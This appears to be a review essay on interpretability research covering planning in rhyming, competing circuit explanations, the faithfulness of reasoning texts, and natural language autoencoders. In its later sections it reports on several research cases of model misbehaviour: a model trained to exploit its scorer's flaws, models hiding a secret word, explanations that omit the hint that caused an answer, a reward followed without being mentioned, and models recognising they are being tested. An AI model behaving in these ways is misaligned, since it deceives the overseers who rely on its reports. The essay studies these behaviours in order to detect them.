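In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as evidence of planning only if it represented a later word and if suppressing it early removed that word, changed the next word and changed something in between. They found no such feature. Some features responded to sounds and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab", and they combined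 to produce "habit" only at the end, so the model had improvised the rhyme.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it wrote a comma in a sorting command because it was going to need a "1" a few symbols later. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", it closed the bracket instead.

Maar and colleagues reached a more general conclusion from 23 models, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism. They took the average difference in activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at the end of a couplet's first line. This changed both the rhyme of the second line and the words leading up to it. To check whether those words prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model fill in the ending. It often supplied the new rhyme even though the first line was no longer in its input.

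In most of these models, however, the change worked well only at the last word of the first line, not at the newline. So the models might never store a plan, and instead refer back to the word they have to rhyme with each time they generate a new word.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this by separating information a model holds from information it uses. In the largest models of three families, they could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the newline. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this moved the ending to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), though they used only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. These two models held information about the rhyme at the newline but relied on the last word of the first line,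 so finding the information there is not enough to show that a model planned the rhyme.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), the latter of whom also worked on the rabbit experiment, set a stricter standard for planning. A plan must lead the model to produce a particular later word and also shape the words before it to fit that word. They found this in a simple task. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model completed "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" helped it produce "an" instead of "a".

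Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of this kind in couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the second lines they wrote were no better suited to that rhyme than their original lines. Hanna and Ameisen instead describe a model that writes most of the second line without a plan, then retrieves the right sound from the first line as the end approaches. This account is also a clear sequence of events, so the version with a plan is no easier to tell as a story.

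In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) examined the newline in four models much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, injecting a word there made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 lines, but only 38 lines ended on the new rhyme, compared with 21 when nothing was changed. For example, "Around the beach he soon found out" starts with the injected word but keeps the original rhyme. Jacopin also replaced all the activity at the newline with activity from a poem that was identical except for the word to rhyme with. The new rhyme then appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was changed.

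Jacopin calls this a boundary condition, not a refutation, because larger models may plan where small ones don't. The results can also depend heavily on which feature is chosen. In one setting, the injected word became 3.5 times as likely with one feature and 33,860 times as likely with another. Even the larger increase left the word's probability below 1%, so reporting only the ratio would exaggerate the effect.

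The finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared for "rabbit" in this couplet still stands, but this evidence counts against a general claim that language models rhyme by planning. Results from rhyming may also not generalize to other tasks. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that small models had distinct features for rhyming sounds but no comparable features for types of code or for cooking, so researchers could not use the same method to locate plans for those tasks.

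### The cases that make good stories

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. They call these cases a biased sample and treat them as proof that a mechanism exists in a particular context, not that it is common. Even in these cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

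This selection could make language models look more orderly than they are, so a collection of clear accounts is weak evidence that most computations are clear. Researchers are more likely to understand and publish a computation that runs through a few nameable steps, while one that depends on hundreds of small influences may end up among the other three quarters.

The diagrams also depend on the researchers' choices. Lindsey and colleagues describe them as highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications, and conclude that "there is almost always more to the mechanism than the narratives we use".

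### Three explanations of one kind of network

Disagreements about language models are hard to settle because nobody knows the complete mechanism. A much smaller network, trained on a task that mathematicians fully understand, should be easier to explain.

A stack of five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group. Several teams have trained networks with one hidden layer to take two rearrangements and output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing both in order. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, so a computer can check every answer.

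*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) offers an explanation based on matrices, which here are square tables of numbers. A matrix can represent each rearrangement, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. The paper proposes that the network represents both rearrangements as matrices, multiplies them and chooses the answer that best fits the product.

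Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and reached "completely different conclusions". In their account, neurons detect where individual cards end up.

Suppose a neuron checks whether the bottom card ends up on top. It receives one number for the place to which the first rearrangement moves the bottom card, and another for the place from which the second rearrangement takes the new top card:

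| Place in the stack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rearrangement moves the bottom card here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second rearrangement takes the top card from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers add up to zero only if the places are the same, which means the bottom card ends up on top. The neuron can't pass on a negative sum, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of card and place, are enough to identify the combined rearrangement.

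Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions and believed they had completely explained the network. They also worked hard to find out why the earlier team had reached a different answer, and concluded that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation even in such a simple setting.

In 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had found real properties of individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had left part of the multiplication unexplained, and the description by Stander and colleagues fit many different networks, including ones that would give wrong answers.

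Wu and colleagues' account combines the two. The matrices move a small set of points onto one another, much as turning a tetrahedron moves its corners. For five cards, the simplest set has five points, and the network needs a neuron for each ordered pair, or 25 in total. This also explains why the networks learned one type of matrix much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled the first team. According to Wu and colleagues, the rarer type needs ten points and therefore 100 neurons.

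#### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues also tested explanations more strictly than by judging whether they sound right. They turned explanations into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy without trying every pair of inputs. If an explanation captures how the network works, its program can save time and still give a minimum close to the true accuracy.

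They trained 100 networks on the card task. The account by Stander and colleagues guaranteed an accuracy of only 0% for every network, which is useless because no network can do worse. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, and took about a third of the time needed to check every pair. For roughly half of the networks, however, the guarantee was also 0%. Many of these turned out not to work as their account described, so they claim to understand only about half of the networks.

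A guarantee of 0% does not prove an explanation wrong, since the program's assumptions may have been too cautious. But interventions can appear to support a false explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier team's interventions on a network for which that team's explanation could not be true, and the results still pointed in the same direction. An intervention can therefore expose a bad explanation, but passing the test is weaker evidence for a good one. In language models, too, the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is good evidence that the features for Texas matter, but many accounts of the rest of the computation could predict the same change.

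*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) cites all three accounts as evidence that the mathematics of these matrices is useful for describing such networks, and *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) still uses the task and training set-up of Stander and colleagues. Someone who read only the first paper in 2023 would have had a clear and partly correct explanation, with no obvious sign that anything was missing.

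### More than one circuit can fit

Even extensive evidence may support more than one explanation of a model's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on simple logical tasks so that they could list all the candidate explanations and check them against the criteria researchers normally use. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

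Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. It might check that at least one switch is on and then rule out the case in which both are. Or it might check separately for "only the left" and "only the right" and answer "yes" if it finds either. Both methods give the correct answer for all four positions of the switches, so we can't tell from the answers alone which one the network uses. Examining the network's internals may help, but Méloux and colleagues found that incompatible explanations could still meet the usual criteria.

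Jurors at least hear from an opposing side, whereas a paper about a circuit usually presents only one account.

These results come from tiny networks, so they don't show how often the problem arises in large ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines the question in language models by testing every subset of the small groups of neurons that researchers might present as a circuit. It also cites earlier studies in which other parts of a model took over when researchers disabled the main ones. Such backups can make an important part look unnecessary.

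### Useful summary or selective evidence

The best argument for short accounts is that the full graphs are almost unusable without them. Lindsey and colleagues found that the raw data was not very useful on its own, so they built an interactive tool to explore it. With it, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two. Other researchers can then learn from a short account what to change and what to expect.

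The written summary of the rabbit example has already given other researchers much more to disagree with than a graph alone would have. Jacopin divided it into three claims: that the intervention works at only one position, that this position is the newline, and that features for the planned word are active there. Results from the small models supported only the first claim.

The argument against short accounts is that at each step from the graph to the story, researchers can keep the evidence that fits their account and drop the rest. They choose the prompts, name the features, remove weak links and decide how strong an intervention should be. Even if they make each choice honestly, their account can end up neater than the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this research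 for AI safety. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model using their own methods would be only weak evidence that it was safe.

A short account can avoid some of these problems without getting much longer. The Dallas story needs only one more sentence to mention the shortcut, and the rabbit story needs a clause saying that the researchers found planned words in about half the poems. It is harder to tell readers about explanations that nobody has thought of, but an author can at least name the rival explanations that the experiments have ruled out.

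All of these studies tested models rather than readers, so they can't show whether a story or an exposition gives people a better understanding of a circuit. To test this, researchers could write both versions of the Dallas account with the same facts, including the shortcut, and then ask readers what would happen if someone suppressed only the features for Texas. Readers who understood the shortcut should realise that the model might still answer "Austin", while those who remembered only "Dallas, Texas, Austin" would probably expect it to fail.

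## Explanations that models write about their own computation

Lindsey and colleagues built graphs and ran interventions before they wrote about Dallas and the rabbit. Language models can also write accounts of their own computation. The most familiar kind is reasoning text, which a reasoning model writes step by step before its answer. It resembles a person thinking aloud, with plans and second thoughts.

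A reasoning text is also part of the computation. The model uses the earlier sentences when it writes the next one, and models that write such texts get more answers right. Some sentences therefore cause later ones. A reader who misidentifies these causal links can form a clear but false story about how the model reached its answer.

### Which earlier sentence mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can find these links. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school maths problems, and split the reasoning texts into sentences. They then deleted one sentence and had the model generate a later one again, without randomness in its choice of words, so any difference came from the deletion. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning. On a scale up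 to 10, they counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and excluded the cases in between.

This experiment applies the counterfactual test from research on stories. A researcher can delete a sentence and run the model again, whereas someone analyzing a story has to imagine what Nadia would have done without the screwdriver.

Eighty people with university degrees answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed part of a reasoning text and asked them to pick the one sentence, out of four earlier ones, whose removal would change a marked later sentence. As a hint, participants also saw how the changed sentence began.

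Participants chose correctly 29% of the time (95% confidence interval about 27% to 31%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody got more than 48% right. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

Majority answers were somewhat better. At least half of the participants agreed on an answer to 25 questions, and that answer was correct for 10 of them. The paper's main text correctly gives this as 40%, while the abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%.

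One question shows why the task was so hard. James does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the weekly total. The marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct answer among the four candidates is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When Levy and colleagues deleted that filler sentence, the model started to write about what to find first. Many readers would instead choose the candidate that restates the problem, because it includes the 60 metres. But when the researchers deleted it, the model still wrote that each sprint is 60 metres.

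### What a deleted sentence can show

Levy and colleagues conclude that people fundamentally misread how models use these texts. Whether their results support this depends on what the deletions changed. Here is the sprint question with three others from the test:

| Problem | Deleted sentence | Original later sentence | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | "Each sprint is 60 meters." | "So first, maybe I should find..." |
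| Dance class | "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." | "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25..." |
| Interrupted download | "First, let me break down the problem into parts." | A question about whether the download loses its progress | "Let me break it down step by step." |
| Discounted glasses | "Okay, let's see." | "Wait, is that right?" | "Therefore, the total cost should be..." |

In the dance problem, the deletion changed the wording of the calculation but not the solution, since a quarter of 16 is 0.25 × 16. In the download problem, the model wrote a new version of the deleted sentence. It may have written a question about the lost progress a sentence or two later, but the comparison didn't cover those later sentences.

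The glasses problem is better evidence for Levy and colleagues, because few readers would guess that "Okay, let's see" at the start affects whether the model questions its result seventeen sentences later.

The deletion test can also miss a link that readers correctly see. The model could take the 60 metres from either the restatement or the problem itself, so deleting the restatement may not change the answer even if the model had used it. A better test would change the restatement to 70 metres and check which number the model used.

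The choice of problems and questions also matters. The models solved all 15 problems correctly, so much of what they wrote may have been unnecessary. Levy and colleagues also had to leave out the sentence just before the marked one, where readers would probably expect the closest link, because a model that has lost its last sentence tends to write it again. No group did the same task with reasoning written by people. Readers might be just as bad at guessing what a person would have written next if a sentence such as "Okay, let's see" were removed.

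Readers' accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% for Qwen3-32B's. The second figure is below chance, so readers of Qwen's texts were drawn to the wrong sentences rather than just guessing. With only about 25 questions per model, the difference could come from the particular questions rather than the models.

The experiment is good evidence that people can't tell which sentence made a model write a later one, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solved the problem. Testing that would require asking them to predict what the model does when something in the problem changes.

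In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that collects answers to such questions. It finds odd behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

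Karvonen and colleagues ran the system on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the reasoning text. In some of these cases, the text was unfaithful. This supports Levy and colleagues' broader warning against taking reasoning texts at face value, but it doesn't test their finding about links between sentences.

### Turning an internal state into English

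A reasoning text contains only what the model writes down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, try to put into words what it leaves out. Their method describes an internal state, meaning the long list of activations at one layer of the model and one point in the text. Nobody knows the correct description of such a state, so they train two further copies of the model to check each other:

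1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record one internal state.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives this state and describes it in a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the state.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

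The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt states ÷ squared error of always guessing the average state). If those squared errors are 3 and 10, the fraction is 0.7. The three Claude models they studied reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions carry much, but not all, of the information in the states.

This reward doesn't require readable English. The two copies could do just as well with a private code, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalising the verbalizer during the main training for drifting too far from its earlier style.

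They also tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with these versions, so it seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

To produce the summaries, however, the researchers asked Claude what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. That instruction may partly explain why the summaries fluently describe what a model expects or intends.

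### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot with a newer and larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The verbalizer's text for the end of the first line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this mattered, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text. They used the reconstructor to turn each version into a state, then added the difference between the two states to the model's real state at the newline.

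When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. One new line ended with "a ferocious mouse". The method worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the whole state with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan.

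The edit might have promoted the word "mouse" without affecting any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description of one state so that even numbers brought a penalty instead, and added the resulting difference to that state. The model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit had inserted neither a number nor the word "odd".

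This is good evidence that the state influenced the answer, but the behaviour is fragile. Small changes to the prompt affect how often the model gives even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

### Details that are not there

The descriptions regularly include false details. One description about the carrot poem quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Another, about a passage on Korean history, names a historical source that is not in the passage.

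Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that even the false claims were usually related to the passage. Claims that reappeared in the descriptions of neighbouring states were also more likely to be true. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

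A reader can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but a false claim about what the model intends is much harder to catch, and the researchers measured errors only for claims about the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports that the developers read for recurring themes instead of single claims and look for confirmation by other methods before fully trusting a finding.

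The researchers followed this practice when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian, and the only obvious hint was the user's word "vodka". The descriptions mentioned Russian well before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The descriptions led them to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found that some prompts had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language.

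### Finding a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can be good enough to rebuild a state and still be wrong about what the state does, which they consider a bigger problem than false details. In their example, one part of a description names the words that trigger the state, such as "sorry", and the other gives the state's purpose, which is to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the state. If so, deleting the second part would not make the reconstruction worse, and a false purpose that pointed to the same state would score just as well.

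In the same way, a witness can describe a man well enough for the police to find him and still be wrong about what he did.

Šekrst and Geld accept that changing "rewarded" to "penalized" altered the model's behaviour. They reply that this shows the state affects the answer, but not that the state is a belief. It could instead represent the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of answer.

They raise the same objection to a more important use of the method, detecting whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that the descriptions showed signs of this on 26% of problems in a well-known programming test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The figure fell or stayed the same when the researchers made tests more realistic. But a state that represents artificial wording or a typical exam format would change in the same way. Nobody can look up what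 the model believed, so the advice to confirm findings by other methods is hardest to follow for this use, where confirmation matters most.

#### Tests of the objection

The example about bad news is idealised, since deleting a clause from a real description usually changes the rebuilt state a little. Experiments are needed to measure how much the reconstructor depends on individual claims, and two researchers have run some on smaller models that anyone can download.

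Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted a state better. It was right in all 320 comparisons when the wrong description came from a different conversation, but only 60% of the time when the wrong description differed from the right one in a single false claim. With 35 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the second result runs from about 47% to 73%, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance. However, the "right" descriptions were the verbalizer's own, and some may have contained errors, which would make the task unfairly hard.

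Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced specific claims with false alternatives one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Replacing the claim made a detectable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This figure is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. In one control, where a topic was known to be in the state, the method detected it only 28% of the time.

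Both experiments concern claims about the text, the easiest kind to check. They support Šekrst and Geld's point that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that a particular claim is true. They don't show how often the verbalizer is wrong about what a state does.

Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI system to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The system saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also ask for descriptions of the model's internal states. The descriptions did not improve its predictions, and neither did two other tools for reading internal states. The result was the same for AI systems from three companies.

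This seems to be because the descriptions rarely connect cause and effect. They almost always mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. Readers have to infer the link, as with Katie's bonfire, but without any everyday knowledge of what one state does inside a language model. They may also remember a cause they only inferred as one they read about.

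#### What the descriptions are good at

The method works better for finding out what information a state contains. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word for most of the models by describing how each model's states differed from the original model's.

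Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the small model Qwen3-8B essays in English and asked it to name the writers' native language. It was more accurate when given descriptions of its own internal states than when given the essays. The same was true when it had to identify the ages of bloggers and the periods of old books. The states evidently contained information that the model could not report when asked directly.

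Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success on a harder test, in which an AI investigator had to discover why a model did strange things, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The model had been trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, the investigator found this cause in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them. The researchers could check its answers because other researchers had planted the cause, but an auditor of an ordinary model could not check answers this way.

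#### Rewarding true claims

If the reward ignores whether a claim is true, an obvious remedy is to reward truth as well. Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to compare the descriptions with the text, and rewarded accurate claims. Doing this throughout training reduced false claims but made the descriptions vaguer. For a passage about a Korean language event at a university, the description produced without this reward named the wrong universities. The one produced with it avoided naming any and described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Adding the reward only for a short period at the end of training improved accuracy with much less vagueness.

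The reconstructions continued to improve after the first fifth of training, but the descriptions became less useful for finding out how the model had solved maths problems.

Neither longer training nor a better design made the descriptions more useful for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this information may not be in the states, because it concerns what the model would have done without the hint. If they are right, describing a single state cannot replace an experiment that removes the hint.

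### Training models to explain themselves

Another approach is to run the experiments first and train a model on the results. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer three kinds of question about a model's computation: what activates a given feature, how the output changes if a state from another prompt replaces the current one, and how it changes if part of the prompt is missing. The last two kinds are about what a state or an input does, not just which one it is, and researchers can measure the answers.

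They also wanted to know whether a model explains itself better than another model can. For features of Llama-3.1-8B, the table shows how closely the explanations matched existing labels, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model that wrote the explanations | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, trained | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company, trained | 70 |
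| Llama-3.1-70B, much larger, trained | 64 or 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40 |

The largest model's score depends on how the researchers converted the smaller model's states into a form it could read. Li and colleagues take results like these as evidence that models have privileged access to their own computation. But the earlier version explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as itself, so the advantage seems to come from similar internal states, not from anything like introspection. The labels also came from an automatic procedure, and a model trained to reproduce them will learn their mistakes.

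Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their prompt edits similarly, training a model to answer yes or no when shown one of its own conversations and asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. The trained models improved on new behaviours, on prompts from a different source, and on questions with misleading hints, which had not been part of the training. Training them to write full explanations of their behaviour worked less well, with mixed results. The correct yes-or-no answers had been measured, whereas the written explanations used for training were often compelling but, as the researchers acknowledge, probably partly wrong.

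### What would count against a self-explanation

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks what evidence could show that a model's explanation of its answer drew on the real cause instead of making up a reason to fit the answer. The experiments used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, the added sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. When Eftekharizadeh asked the models why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

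These explanations were clearly incomplete. But a model might use the expert's opinion when writing its explanation without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh examined the models' internal activity. In one model, a pattern of activity indicated very accurately which option the expert had named. Changing this pattern affected how the explanation began more than a similar random change did. Many researchers would take this as evidence that the model was using the expert's opinion.

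Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with the expert's choices scrambled, so that the pattern could not represent what the expert had said. Changing this meaningless pattern produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Most of the effect therefore seemed to come from disturbing the model at that point, whatever the pattern represented. The fourth model passed one test of this kind, but the real and scrambled changes differed in size, which makes the result hard to interpret.

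Eftekharizadeh doesn't conclude that the expert's opinion had no influence on the explanations. The models could have used the opinion in some other way, so a failed test means only that the link hasn't been established.

The same standard could make the experiment on odd and even numbers more convincing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their edit had more effect than a random change to the state. A stricter comparison would replace "reward" with a word unrelated to rewards or penalties, such as "recipe", and scale the resulting change to the same size as the original edit. If the model then gave odd numbers just as often, the original result would be weak evidence that it had represented a penalty.
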